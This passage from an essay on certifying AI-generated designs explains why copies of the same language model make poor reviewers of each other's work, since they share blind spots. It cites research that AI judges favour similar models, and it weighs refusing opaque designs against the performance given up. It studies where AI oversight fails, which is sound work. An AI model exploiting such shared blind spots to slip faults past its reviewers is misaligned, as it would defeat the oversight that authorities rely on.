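The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the designer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. The 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues on AI-written programs is consistent with this: voting helped less when all the programs came from one model.

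Review by copies of the same model removes fewer faults than the model's miss rate suggests, because the copies share some mistakes. Suppose a model misses 100 of every 1,000 faults in a trial, 50 because it never recognises faults of that kind and 50 by chance. One copy of the model writes a design with 1,000 such faults, checks its own work and removes 900. A second copy then reviews the design and finds nearly all of the 50 faults that the first missed by chance, but none of the 50 that neither can recognise, so about 53 remain. An assessor who expected the second copy to miss one fault in ten would have predicted 10. Adding more copies would never reduce the number below 50.

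Hiding the first copy's reasoning from the reviewers, as Sumner did, prevents them from being persuaded by it but does not remove weaknesses they all acquired in training. Reviewers from different developers should help more, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest that they also share mistakes. Conventional tools such as Rust's compiler follow fixed rules, so the faults they miss are more likely to differ from those the reviewers miss. An authority can measure a reviewer by giving it the actual designer's finished work, whose remaining faults are already known from service, instead of work with faults planted at random.

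### Refusing the design

An authority could refuse designs that nobody can follow. EASA's planned restriction on learned components would do this for the most critical items. Refusing them requires no new science and gives applicants a reason to look for designs that people can understand.

The loss from rejecting a design that no expert can follow varies greatly. The first evolved ST5 antennas were only about as good as the hand-made one, so rejecting them would have lost little performance. The USC group reports amplifiers and receivers that do better than conventional designs, and Gruet reports that work which used to take six months to a year now takes days or two weeks. Keeping the old design can also be harmful. After 2,000 repeated builds in one test, the last Zig version of Bun was using 6,745 megabytes of memory because it failed to release memory it no longer needed, while the Rust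 version was using 609 megabytes.

How much performance is worth giving up depends on how bad the worst failure could be. An opaque controller for an electricity grid might save 20 lives a year by preventing blackouts, or 400 over twenty years. If its worst failure would kill 300 people, refusing it saves lives only if the assessor expects more than one such failure in that time. If the worst failure would kill a million, a probability above one in 2,500 over the same period justifies refusal, and the assessor may be unable to show that the probability is lower.

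A certifier who cannot follow a design can at least ask how much better it performs than one she could follow. The applicant could run its search twice, the second time allowing only layouts or programs that an engineer can divide into separate parts and explain. It would then submit the best result from each search. If the opaque chip is 2 per cent more efficient, the authority gives up little by insisting on the explainable one. If it is twice as efficient, the authority could accept it where a failure would only drop a phone call, but require the explainable chip in an aircraft's radar.
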